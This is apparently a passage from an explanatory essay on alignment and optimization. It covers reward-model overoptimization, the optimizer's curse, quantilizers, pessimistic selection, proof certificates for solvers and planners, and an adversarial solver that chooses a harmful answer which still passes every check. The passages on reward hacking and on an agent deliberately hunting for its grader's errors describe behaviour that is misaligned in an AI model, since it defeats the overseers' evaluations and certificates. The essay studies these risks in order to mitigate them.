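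These results concern perfect models. A commenter objected that no physical machine could be one, so the proofs don't establish that any system people can build is safe. Another replied that complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with problem size, while people have fixed limits. For example, he can solve a SAT problem with fewer than ten clauses, even though SAT is hard in general, but he can't multiply a trillion numbers, even though that is easy in theory. The same caution applies to Opt, because its obstacles concern how difficulty grows, not how much computation is needed at the sizes people actually use.

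Research on debate has come closer to addressing how much computing power alignment requires. In a debate, AI systems argue before a judge with far less computing power. One version pairs a prover, which makes the argument, with an estimator, which judges how likely its steps are to be true. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that the estimator needs some multiple of the prover's computing power, and it lists finding protocols that still work when the players have less computing power as an open problem.

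*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, December 2021) returns to the problem of getting π⁺ to reveal what π knows, in a different form. It describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond by searching for actions whose predicted camera footage looks good. Some of those actions replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The model that predicts the footage must in some sense represent the tampering, so the goal is to train a reporter that answers questions about it.

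The obvious method is to train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to know the answer. An honest reporter, which translates the model's knowledge into human terms, would score perfectly on these cases. So would a reporter that predicts what a person watching the footage would believe, but it would still say the diamond is safe after a theft nobody can see. If people mislabel even a few training cases, this second reporter scores higher because it reproduces their mistakes. A perfect optimizer makes this worse, because Opt would be certain to reject the honest reporter when there are such mistakes. This is the gap in Christiano's 2019 plan, which had no score that π⁺ could maximize only by being honest.

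Christiano and colleagues were optimistic about making significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards solving the problem or towards understanding clearly why it is hard. ARC's more recent overview describes a related hope of detecting when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons. Its author writes that nobody has turned this hope into a precise conjecture and that it has mostly been set aside for now.

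Some recent papers claim impossibility results about verifying alignment, which is a different question. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) claims that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour is aligned. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites proofs that verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, and that no general verification method can exist for architectures able to run any program. It adds that particular systems may still be easy to verify.

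A designer with Opt needs only one good policy and an argument for it, not a verifier that works on every policy, so she can discard any policy that is too complicated to check. The result about neural networks wouldn't stop her, because Opt solves NP-complete problems by definition. The result about arbitrary programs wouldn't stop her either if she limits her policies' running time and input length, since that leaves finitely many cases to check.

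## What happens when search works against an imperfect evaluator

Opt returns the highest-scoring string regardless of why it scored well, so one badly overrated policy is enough to spoil the result. Real search programs are weaker because they compare only a hundred or ten thousand candidates, and they may never encounter the evaluator's worst errors. How much an imperfect evaluator degrades their results depends on the kind of errors it makes and how extensively the program searches.

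### The optimizer's curse

Suppose every itinerary has a true value to the customer, but the planner sees only a score, which is the true value plus an error. Values and errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An average itinerary is worth 0, and about one in six is worth more than 1.

The scores have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so their standard deviation is 1.41. The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the best of 100 scores averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5. Since values and errors have the same variance, half of a high score is error on average, and the customer gets a trip worth about 1.8.

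Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that the chosen option is, on average, worth less than its estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased. Errors that average zero across all options are positive on average for the chosen one, because an overestimated option is more likely to be chosen. For example, if three options are each worth 0 and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85.

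The customer still gains from the search. A perfect evaluator would have found her a trip worth 2.5, but 1.8 is much better than 0. A longer search does better still, with the best of 10,000 itineraries scoring 5.4 and being worth 2.7. Larger errors reduce the gain without reversing it. If the errors have a standard deviation of 3, only a tenth of a high score reflects real value, so the best of 100 itineraries scores 7.9 but is worth 0.8.

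### Errors with heavy tails

These figures depend on very large errors being extremely rare. A standard normal error exceeds 5 about once in 3.5 million draws. Suppose instead that every error is at least 1 and exceeds z with probability 1/z², so one in 25 exceeds 5. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed.

Among 100 itineraries, about one now has a true value above 2.3, and about one has an error above 10. Among 10,000, about one has a true value above 3.7, and about one has an error above 100. The top score is therefore almost entirely error. For large s, an itinerary that scores s has a true value of about 3/s on average, so the top scorer among 100 has a true value of roughly 0.3, and the top scorer among 10,000 roughly 0.03. Comparing a handful of itineraries helps the customer, but taking the top scorer from a great many is hardly better than picking one at random.

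Errors unrelated to a plan's true value can't make the choice worse than random on average. That happens only when the evaluator favours bad plans. The formula that recommended a night on the terminal floor favoured them because leaving out the hotel was part of what made the trip cheap.

### The experiments of 2022

Measuring this with human judges would take an enormous number of ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model in place of the humans. They treated the scores from this "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters, as the true quality of an answer. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

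One of their search methods was best-of-n sampling. A language model writes n answers, the proxy scores them, and the program returns the one with the highest score. Gao and colleagues then looked up what the gold model thought of it. They measured the amount of search by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of returned answers has moved from that of the model's ordinary answers. For best-of-n,

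KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This gives 3.6 for 100 answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If a proxy's peak came at 20 answers, for example, the whole gain would be gone at about 9,700.

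Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training comparisons gave better gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues also noted that independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall in the true score, since it would then keep rising with the proxy score. The errors must have had heavier tails or been connected with bad answers.

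*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) has since proposed a law that also includes the amount of preference data. The law accounts for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in an experiment that used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The gold standard in both experiments is still a network, so the results show how quickly two networks come to disagree under search. People might start to disagree with a proxy earlier or later than a gold model does.

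### Where more candidates start to hurt

Best-of-n can make any particular answer at most n times as likely as it was before. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, used facts of this kind to limit how far its result falls short of a good comparison policy. With scores between 0 and 1, and leaving out constant factors, the shortfall is at most

C · ln(1/ε)/n + ε√n.

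Here ε is the evaluator's typical error on the model's ordinary answers, and C measures how rare good answers are (10 if one in ten is good). The first term falls as n grows because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term rises because an error that is rare in ordinary answers can become n times as common among returned answers.

With ε = 0.01 and C = 10, the sum is 0.56 for 100 answers, 0.31 for 440, and 1.0, the full length of the scale, for 10,000. Only the shape of the curve is informative, because the constants are missing. Huang and colleagues also constructed cases in which best-of-n does get worse in this way, so the rise isn't just an artefact of a loose bound.

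*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that the average true score changes direction at most once as n increases. The score may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The theorem's name, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", slightly overstates the result, because the score may rise throughout.

Suppose an evaluator ranks itineraries from 0 to 1. Each is worth exactly its rank, except that those ranked in the top 5 per cent are worthless. The best of n is then worth, on average,

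n/(n + 1) × 0.95ⁿ⁺¹.

A random itinerary is worth 0.45. The value of the evaluator's top choice peaks at 0.62 when it chooses from four itineraries. It falls to 0.52 with ten and 0.07 with fifty, because a set of fifty has a 92 per cent chance of including at least one of the worthless ones. An evaluator that judges 95 per cent of itineraries correctly can therefore be nearly useless to a planner that compares fifty.

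### Search guided by step-by-step scorers

Best-of-n scores finished answers, but a planner usually scores partial plans as well, so a scoring error can remove a good plan before it is complete. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes a common method, beam search over reasoning steps. The program might keep the four best partial solutions, have the model write four continuations of each, score the sixteen results, and repeat.

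Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, worked out how many candidates such a selection can usefully compare. They assume that one candidate is right and the rest are wrong, that the right one is better by Δ, and that the scorer's errors are normal with standard deviation σ. The highest of n − 1 errors is about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)). Search is expected to help as long as this is smaller than Δ, which gives a limit of

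n = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²).

The limit is 8 candidates if Δ is twice σ, and nearly 3,000 if Δ is four times σ. The formula uses a deliberately pessimistic assumption that a larger pool contains more wrong candidates but no more right ones.

One study tested three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions in ten subjects. It scored candidate reasoning steps either by the model's own confidence in its text or with a network trained to judge whether a step is correct. With the trained scorer, comparing 16 candidates per step raised accuracy by 8.9, 6.2 and 3.4 percentage points over no selection. With the confidence scorer, accuracy stayed level for one model and fell by 3.9 and 5.4 points for the others. The larger fall may be partly chance, since that result had a standard error of 3.4 points.

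This fits the idea that a noisier scorer supports less search, but it doesn't test the formula closely. The experiments used at most sixteen candidates, so they never reached the trained scorer's limit. With sixteen candidates, one repetition on one subject took about a week on an A100 GPU.

Keeping several partial solutions protects against occasional errors by the evaluator. According to *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026), a program that keeps only one path can lose the right one to a single overrated dead end, while a program that keeps four loses it only if four dead ends outrank it at once. The risk recurs at every step, so with a 1 per cent chance of losing the right path each time, a 20-step solution fails 18 per cent of the time. According to the same paper, Monte Carlo tree search could help by separating good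 paths from bad ones more clearly, but it would still select for any remaining errors.

The search method can also be at fault, because an accurate evaluator may measure something other than what the search needs. For example, a scorer might correctly rate trips that begin with a flight to Madrid as better on average than trips that begin with a flight to Porto. If the single best trip goes through Porto, a program that keeps only the options with the highest averages will discard it. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives an example in which beam search does badly even though the value function has no estimation error. For a 40-step plan, keeping as many as 524,288 partial plans wouldn't be enough.

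### Quantilizers

One remedy is to optimize less. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an AI that tries to make as much money as possible on the stock market, regardless of whether this causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a base distribution P of actions that people consider reasonably safe, such as itineraries booked by human travel agents. It ranks the actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q.

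In the definition given by *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), an action x above the cut-off has probability P(x)/q, while one below it has probability zero. No action is therefore more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If h(x) is the harm an action does, and is never negative, then

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under P.

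The bound holds no matter how badly the evaluator misjudges the harmful actions. Suppose one human booking in 10,000 strands the customer abroad for days. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer strands at most one customer in 100, and with q = 0.1, at most one in 1,000. A maximizer whose evaluator overrated those bookings might choose one every time. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking an apple at random from a large heap in which one apple is rotten.

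The main loss is in quality. With the normal values and errors used earlier, an itinerary from the top 1 per cent is worth 1.9 on average and one from the top 10 per cent is worth 1.2, compared with 2.7 for the best of 10,000. Runtime need not increase. A program that knows the cut-off score needs about 1/q draws to find an itinerary above it, so q = 0.01 takes about 100 draws instead of 10,000.

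The guarantee weakens quickly if the program quantilizes each step separately. With q = 0.1 and six steps, a harmful itinerary could become a million times as likely. Quantilizing whole itineraries is safer.

A bigger difficulty is finding a suitable P. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues want a distribution from which a random action is safe but an action in the top 1 per cent is likely to solve the task. Past bookings may provide one for planning a trip to Lisbon, but if nobody has cured a disease, past attempts contain no successful plan, so the top 1 per cent of them won't either. The post *when to use quantilization* explains that quantilizing gives the highest expected score for a given cap on how much likelier any action may become than it is under P. This helps only if harm is already rare under P.

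*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that quantilizing will significantly reduce performance because it restricts an agent's planning everywhere, and doesn't expect it to be cost-effective. That seems right for tasks where good plans are very rare. But developers already widely use best-of-n, which is nearly the same as quantilizing when n is small. Choosing the best of 100 draws can make an answer at most 100 times as likely as it is in a single draw, which is the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

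### Pessimistic and regularized selection

A program can also consider many candidates but trust the highest scores less. Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm that does this in three steps.

1. It draws n answers and scores them.
2. It gives each answer the weight max(0, (score − λ)/β), choosing λ so that the weights average 1.
3. It goes through the answers in random order, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one accepted.

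The setting β controls how cautious the rule is. With scores from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, no answer becomes more than about ten times as likely as before. A more familiar rule, which weights answers by exp(score/β), could give one answer about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times the weight of another.

Huang and colleagues proved that, for a fixed β, the algorithm's result never falls below a certain level, however many answers it draws. With the right β, its guarantee is also within a constant factor of the best possible for any method that only draws and scores answers. For this it needs on the order of 1/ε answers, compared with 1/ε^(2/3) for best-of-n. If ε is 0.001, that is about 1,000 answers instead of 100, again ignoring constants.

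The comparison with best-of-n used grade-school mathematics questions, with 8,192 answers per question and four scorers of different sizes. The figures are percentage changes in accuracy relative to the model's unselected answers.

| Size of scorer | Best-of-n | Pessimistic selection |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
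| 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

Each figure has a margin of about one point. Pessimism prevented a loss with the weakest scorer and made little difference with the strongest. The comparison slightly favours pessimism, because the researchers reported the best value of β they found. In many of their other tests, the difference between the methods was not statistically significant.

Newer proposals are cautious in different ways. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of unfamiliar answers. It detects them by a network's prediction error, which takes an extra calculation for each answer. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) describes a variant of best-of-N that provably removes over-optimization, but says it may be too conservative in practice. Excellent answers are often unusual too, so a cautious program may reject them. *Best-of-Tails*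 (2026) tries to limit this loss by selecting greedily when the scores have light tails and conservatively when they have heavy ones.

Developers who train a model against an evaluator often subtract from its score a penalty for KL divergence from the original model. In their 2022 experiments, Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked no better than stopping training sooner, though they warned that this result might depend on their settings. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that the penalty can fail completely when the evaluator's errors are heavy-tailed.

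Suppose the evaluator's errors exceed z with probability 1/z², and a policy behaves normally 999 times in 1,000 but otherwise picks an itinerary whose error exceeds a million. Its average score rises by more than 1,000, but customers gain practically nothing. Its KL divergence from normal behavior is only about 0.02, a tenth of the divergence for best-of-two. Training won't necessarily find such a policy, and the problem can't occur if the score has an upper limit or light tails.

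### Stopping early

Of these remedies, only stopping the search near the peak always saves time. Taylor and colleagues cite computer games, whose designers often limit how deeply the opponent searches because the real goal, a challenging but enjoyable game, is hard to specify. A planner could likewise stop after twenty itineraries.

Khalaf and colleagues first estimate the peak from a sample of answers that have both a proxy score and a true score. The true scores might come from people or from a judge too expensive for everyday use. The company only has to do this calibration once. The same procedure can tune a softer rule, which picks an answer with probability proportional to exp(λ × score) instead of always taking the top one. In an artificial test where the proxy was wrong about only the top 5 per cent of answers, the softer rule did about 10 per cent better than ordinary best-of-n when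 there were roughly 50 or more answers to choose from.

No single setting suits every request, and Huang and colleagues note that it may be impossible to know in advance where the peak lies for a given prompt. Stopping early also means missing solutions to hard problems. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, a program that stops after 20 attempts will produce a solution only 2 per cent of the time.

### Better evaluators

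In the table above, replacing the smallest scorer with the largest improved best-of-n by almost 19 points. Keeping the smallest scorer but selecting more cautiously improved it by 6.5 points. Dalal and colleagues also conclude that improving the scorer is far more effective than widening the search.

This remedy preserves quality but takes time. A scorer with 7 billion parameters needs roughly five times as much computation per answer as one with 1.4 billion. Collecting more comparisons or distilling a careful judge adds work before deployment instead, as in Christiano's scheme.

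The earlier shortcut of having a careful judge examine only the ten top-ranked itineraries can fail badly. If the evaluator that is wrong about its top 5 per cent ranks 1,000 itineraries, the top ten will almost certainly all be worthless, and even a perfect judge will have nothing good to choose. The judge should also see some candidates from further down the list.

### Whether the search or the evaluator is at fault

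The experiment by Dalal and colleagues comes close to separating the effect of the evaluator from the effect of the search. The same models ran the same search with two scorers, and more search helped with only one of them. In most of these cases, the error comes from the evaluator, and the search determines how often that error decides the outcome. The beam search that discards the route through Porto is an exception, because a different search method could correct it without changing the scores.

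Search may still be harmful even if the evaluator is at fault. The candidates in these experiments were mostly ordinary samples from a language model, so the search could exploit only errors that the model produced by chance. An agent that deliberately looks for its grader's mistakes, as in Turner's argument, could find errors that no sample of 60,000 would contain. The measured peaks are therefore of little use for estimating how much deliberate search an evaluator can withstand.

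The peak disappears when the evaluator is exact. The number of answers that minimizes Huang's bound grows without limit as ε approaches zero, and so does the number of useful candidates in Dalal's formula as σ approaches zero. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 solves a problem and a checker, such as a program that verifies proofs, never accepts a wrong answer. The chance of having a solution is 63 per cent after 1,000 attempts and over 99 per cent after 5,000.

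Many of the answers that an almost exact checker accepts can be wrong. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and the checker wrongly accepts one bad answer in 1,000, about half the answers it accepts will be wrong, and searching longer doesn't change that proportion. On a harder problem, where one attempt in 100,000 succeeds, 99 per cent of the accepted answers will be wrong. A small rate of false acceptance therefore matters most on harder problems, which are also the ones that need the most search. An exact checker accepts no answer that violates the specification, but it checks only what the specification states.

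## What it costs to make solvers and planners prove their answers

Exact checkers already exist for constraint solvers. A certifying algorithm outputs a certificate with each answer, and a small, separate checker uses the certificate to verify that the answer is correct. The solver can be arbitrarily complicated because nobody has to trust it.

There are good reasons not to trust solvers. *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) reports that certificates exposed nine solutions that Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, wrongly reported as optimal. The certificates also exposed four wrong results from Exact SCIP, which uses exact arithmetic to avoid rounding errors.

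Pollitt, in *Efficient Certificate Checking*, lists five levels of trust, from lowest to highest: running the solver, testing it, checking its certificates, checking them with a formally verified checker, and formally verifying the solver itself. Vandesande, Coll and Bogaerts (2025), in *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)*, note that formally verifying a whole solver often reduces the speed that made solvers useful.

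### A proof of impossibility in two lines

An assignment that satisfies every clause is its own certificate, but a report that none exists needs a different kind.

Suppose the Tuesday morning flight to Lisbon now lands later, and the customer can reach her meeting in time only by taxi (t). The taxi costs €90, which brings the €420 flight to €510 and breaks the budget. With e, m and h as before, the travel agent's rules are:

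1. e or m;
2. not e, or not m;
3. not e, or h;
4. not e, or not h;
5. not m, or t;
6. not m, or not t.

The solver guesses that e is true, runs into a conflict and records "not e". It then runs into a second conflict without having guessed anything, so it reports that no itinerary exists. Its proof has two lines:

- clause 7: not e (from 3 and 4);
- clause 8: the empty clause (from 7, 1, 5 and 6).

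To check clause 7, the checker assumes the opposite, that e is true. Clause 3 then makes h true, which violates clause 4. No valid itinerary can include the evening flight, so the checker adds "not e" to its list. Clause 8 is empty, so there is nothing to assume. Clause 7 makes e false, clause 1 then makes m true, and clause 5 makes t true, which violates clause 6. The six rules therefore contradict each other.

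This method is called reverse unit propagation. The result doesn't depend on how the solver arrived at "not e". If the solver had written "not m (from 3 and 4)", the checker would have rejected the line, even though "not m" follows from clauses 5 and 6.

### What SAT certificates cost

DRAT, long the standard proof format in the annual SAT Competition, records only the new clauses and which old ones the checker may delete. In the example, it records only "not e" and the empty clause. The checker has to find the clauses that justify each line, repeating part of the solver's work. LRAT, which *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) introduced, also numbers the clauses and lists the ones that justify each step, as the two lines above do, so the checker only has to follow the list.

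Checking proofs used to be slow. The 2016 competition allowed 5,000 seconds for solving a problem and 20,000 for verifying the proof, according to *Fast Verifying Proofs of Propositional Unsatisfiability via Window Shifting* (2016). In *DRAT-based Bit-Vector Proofs in CVC4* (2019), a solver for problems about fixed-length binary numbers solved 20,767 of them without proofs and 20,736 while recording the information a proof needs. It completed only 12,877 when it also had to construct an LRAT proof and have it checked.

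LRAT proofs are quick to check, but solvers wrote DRAT proofs, which a separate program had to translate into LRAT. The translation took most of the time that LRAT was supposed to save. *A Flexible Proof Format for SAT Solver-Elaborator Communication* (2021) reported that checking a DRAT proof took about twice as long as solving the problem. It proposed a compromise format, FRAT, in which the solver supplies some of the justifications and the translator finds the rest.

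In *Faster LRAT Checking than Solving with CaDiCaL*, Pollitt, Fleury and Biere (2023) modified a leading solver to write complete LRAT proofs itself, which took about two months of programming. They compared the three formats on 127 problems with no solution from the 2022 competition. Producing and checking the proofs added 180 per cent to the solving time with DRAT, 125 per cent with FRAT and 30 per cent with LRAT. Writing LRAT instead of DRAT slowed the solver itself by about 5 per cent.

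Proofs can be very large because a solver logs every clause, as there is no way to tell in advance which ones it will need. Pollitt and colleagues wrote a program that works backwards from the empty clause and discards everything the proof doesn't use. In the travel example, it would discard clause 2. It often shrinks a proof to between a third and a half of its original size, and it removed 99 per cent of some proofs about sudoku puzzles. The largest delays came from a group of problems submitted by Amazon's cloud division. The solver took less than ten minutes on each, but translating one 400-megabyte FRAT proof took nearly ten hours and produced a 3.8-gigabyte LRAT proof.

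A checker can have bugs too. Lammich's *Fast and Verified UNSAT Certificate Checking* describes a checker with a formal proof that it accepts a file only if the file encodes a formula with no solution. The proof covers both the code that reads the file and the checking algorithm, down to the low-level code that a compiler turns into machine instructions. The unverified prototypes took about 40 hours to build, and the verified version took another 200.

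Lammich's checker runs alongside the solver and reads the proof as the solver writes it, which avoids storing the proof file. On 151 problems from the 2022 competition, it added about 6 per cent to computation and 80 per cent to memory use. Verified results arrived 10 per cent later than unchecked answers. An older verified checker, cake_lpr, took 43 per cent longer than plain solving and failed on 13 problems. *Happy Ending* (2024) used cake_lpr in the same way to help prove a theorem in geometry, and also reports little overhead.

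For SAT, then, the overhead of certification can be as low as the 10 per cent that Christiano guessed society could cope with. It probably also meets his standard for growth. A checker that follows a complete list of justifications only repeats derivations the solver has already made, so its running time shouldn't grow faster than the solver's.

### Budgets and other numerical constraints

Clauses are a clumsy way to express a budget, because somebody has to list every combination that costs too much. A pseudo-Boolean constraint does it in one line, with each variable counting as 1 if true and 0 if false:

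390e + 420m + 130h + 90t ≤ 500.

VeriPB is a proof system for constraints of this kind. Its rules let a solver add constraints, multiply them, and divide them with rounding. For example, m and t can't be negative, so the budget implies 390e + 130h ≤ 500. Dividing by 130 gives 3e + h ≤ 3.85, and since the left side is a whole number, the solver can round the right side down to 3. The customer therefore can't have both the evening flight and the hotel, which is clause 4.

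VeriPB can also certify that an answer is the best one. The solver logs its cheapest itinerary, adds a constraint that the price must be lower, and derives a contradiction.

Logging these proofs usually takes little extra time. *Certifying MIP-based Presolve Reductions for 0-1 Integer Linear Programs* (2024) found that it added less than 6 per cent to the time for simplifying a problem before solving it. Checking the proofs takes more time, as two recent experiments on MaxSAT, the optimization version of SAT, show. *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations* tested a solver that repeatedly computes the lowest-penalty way to avoid all the conflicts found so far. Vandesande and colleagues tested a branch-and-bound solver, which abandons a partial assignment once it can no longer lead to a better solution than the best one found.

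| | Hitting-set solver | Branch-and-bound solver |
|---|---:|---:|
| Problems solved without logging | 746 | 701 |
| Problems solved with logging | 741 | 695 |
| Median slowdown from logging | 10.7% | 19% |
| Slowdown exceeded on a tenth of problems | 100% | 361% |
| Median checking time ÷ solving time | 5.9 | 42.9 |
| Proofs checked within ten hours | 712 | 485 |

At the branch-and-bound solver's median overhead, an answer that took two seconds to find would take almost a minute and a half to check. The checker also ran out of time or memory on 210 of that solver's 695 proofs, so a company that acted only on checked answers would have to discard 30 per cent of the solver's answers. Vandesande and colleagues consider this overhead too high for practical use.

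They also see ways to reduce it. Many steps in their proofs lack a list of justifications, so the checker has to search for them, as DRAT checkers do. Adding the lists might help as much as it did for SAT, and other researchers are working on a faster checker and a program to trim the proofs. *The Refutation Gap* (2026) cites a newer set of tools for pseudo-Boolean optimization, which includes a formally verified checker. The tools' developers describe the overhead as close to that of SAT solving.

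The extra computing time also depends on how people want to use the result. *PBLean* (2026) converts VeriPB proofs into theorems in Lean, a language for formal mathematics, so that mathematicians can use them in larger proofs. The conversion took about 200 seconds for a problem that CakePB, a verified checker for VeriPB proofs, checked in under one second.

### Certificates for plans

A planner can report that its plan works, that no plan exists, or that its plan is optimal. The first claim is the easiest to check. Validators such as VAL and INVAL go through the plan in order, confirm that each action is possible at that point, and check that the goal holds at the end. For a six-step booking, they check only six actions and the goal, however many itineraries the planner searched.

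The other two claims are about every possible plan. Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025) say in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* that certificates for unsolvable tasks already cover a wide range of planning algorithms, but that certificates of optimality are still at an early stage. One earlier method made the planning task exponentially larger, and another worked with only some kinds of planner.

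Their own certificate is a description of the situations that the planner's actions could lead to, and of the least it could cost to get there. Suppose the travel agent can book five connections:

- home to Lisbon for €420;
- home to Madrid for €170;
- Madrid to Lisbon for €140;
- home to Porto for €190;
- Porto to Lisbon for €130.

The planner returns the route through Madrid as the cheapest, at €310. Its certificate gives a lower bound on what the customer has spent at each of the four places they can be: €0 at home, €170 in Madrid, €190 in Porto and €310 in Lisbon. The verifier checks three things.

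1. The description is true at the start, when she is at home and has spent nothing.
2. No connection can make it false. For example, anyone who has spent at least €190 to reach Porto will have spent at least €320 on arriving in Lisbon, which is more than €310.
3. It doesn't allow her to be in Lisbon for less than €310.

Together these prove that no cheaper plan exists, and the verifier never has to list the plans. If the description left out Lisbon and still passed the first two checks, it would prove that she can't get there at any price.

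Dold and colleagues show how A*, a standard planning algorithm, can write such certificates as it runs. A* first explores the situations with the lowest estimated plan cost, which is the cost so far plus a lower bound on the remaining cost. For each situation it explores, it logs a constraint, which takes about as long as writing down the situation. They argue that logging therefore slows the planner by only a constant factor, provided that it can also prove its lower bounds efficiently, which they show for two common kinds of bound.

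A constant factor would meet Christiano's minimum standard, but the argument for one covers only writing the certificate. For checking, the paper claims only a running time polynomial in the size of the task and certificate, which could still grow too fast to meet the standard. The paper gives no measured running times, so a practical certificate of optimality for planning might add 20 per cent to the total time or multiply it by 40.

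These certificates also limit the choice of planner. A* needs a proof that its estimates never exceed the true remaining cost. A trained value function, like the one that guides tree search in AlphaZero, comes with no such proof. A company could still validate each plan its learned planner produced, but proving that the plan was the best available would require a different planner or a good deal of extra computation.

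### What the proof leaves out

A certificate covers the problem the solver received, which may differ from the problem people wanted to solve. *The Refutation Gap* describes a search for the smallest program of a certain kind. Its encoding leaves out some candidates to save time, on the grounds that at least one of the smallest programs will always remain. The DRAT proof shows that the encoded formula has no solution, but not that leaving out those candidates was justified. VeriPB can certify some arguments of this kind.

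*RPX* (2026) certifies changes that AI agents make to numerical models, such as rewriting a scheduling problem to run faster. The certificate relates the new model only to the old one, so somebody still has to confirm that the old one matches the original request in words. *RPX* also uses exact arithmetic, so its results may differ from those of a solver that rounds numbers and accepts a plan very slightly over budget.

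An AI system can write the solver itself. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) includes instructions telling a system that writes SAT solvers to make each solver log VeriPB proofs and to check those proofs with a verified checker. Nobody then has to read the solver's code to know that its proofs that a problem has no solution are sound. But the check accepts any valid assignment, so it doesn't protect people from a solver that picks a harmful one.

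### Valid answers that an adversary chose

In a 2017 discussion in the comments under *Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda*, Dai argued that an AI could safely use a SAT solver for certain purposes because it could verify the solver's answers. Christiano replied that satisfying instances from an arbitrarily powerful adversary "don't seem safe for anything".

He had just said that he trusted his own future reasoning even though he would keep using tools he didn't fully understand. He meant that this trust must rest on something other than verifying the answer. He wasn't warning people against ordinary SAT solvers.

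Dai then offered a different justification: people have fairly strong evidence that such tools hardly affect their eventual conclusions. He added that people would need much stronger assurances in a world with other superintelligent AI systems, which might exploit mistakes that nobody can exploit today. He also asked whether the solver could at least be used safely to break encryption.

The travel agent example illustrates Christiano's point. Suppose 1,024 itineraries satisfy every clause, and one of them books a hotel where the night porter copies guests' credit cards. A solver designed to benefit the porter would always choose that itinerary, which would pass every check. An ordinary solver, with no bias toward that itinerary, would probably choose another. Both solvers would produce equally valid certificates, so the company couldn't use the certificates to tell them apart.

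Dai's encryption example is safer because usually only one key will turn the coded message into readable text, so an adversary can provide or withhold that key but can't choose among several. Yes-or-no questions with certified answers limit a solver in the same way. If the company asks only whether any itinerary costs less than €300, and either answer requires a certificate, the solver can only give the correct answer or none.

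### Leaving the solver less choice

One remedy is to accept an answer only if it is unique. The original four clauses, before the taxi was added, allowed two answers, the morning flight with a pointless hotel room and the same flight without one. Adding "e, or not h" rules out the room unless the customer arrives on Monday evening. To prove that only one answer is left, the company adds a clause that excludes it, "e, or not m, or h", and runs the solver once more to certify that the six clauses now contradict each other. Writing enough clauses to reduce 1,024 itineraries to one is the hard part, because the company must know almost exactly what the customer wants.

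The company could instead fix a rule for choosing among valid answers. For example, it could take the variables in a set order and ask the solver whether a valid itinerary exists with each one false, given the values already settled. If the solver certifies every answer, the rule leads to exactly one itinerary. With 100 variables, this could take 100 runs, although the questions get easier as more values are settled.

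Another possible rule is to require a certificate that no cheaper valid itinerary exists, so the solver can choose only among itineraries tied for the lowest price. But this brings back the problem of over-optimization, since the cheapest valid itinerary may have the traveler spend a night on the terminal floor.

Choosing at random avoids optimizing anything. The company can't rely on an untrusted solver to choose at random, but it can add random conditions to the problem. It picks a random set of variables and flips a coin to decide whether the number of true variables in the set must be even or odd. Each condition eliminates about half the itineraries. Eight of them leave about four of the 1,024, and the one with the dishonest porter survives with a probability of 1/2⁸, so even the worst possible solver can do harm in at most one booking in 256.

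Sometimes no itinerary survives, and the company has to draw new conditions. It should first demand a certificate that none survived, because otherwise the solver could falsely report this until a draw left the porter's itinerary in. DRAT is a bad fit for conditions about even and odd numbers. *Certifying Parity Reasoning Efficiently Using Pseudo-Boolean Proofs* (2022) describes the overhead of earlier DRAT methods for such conditions as prohibitive, and shows that VeriPB avoids it. A solver could also falsely report that it ran out of time, so the company has to limit the number of draws. With ten draws, the porter's itinerary has up to a 4 per cent chance of surviving at least once.

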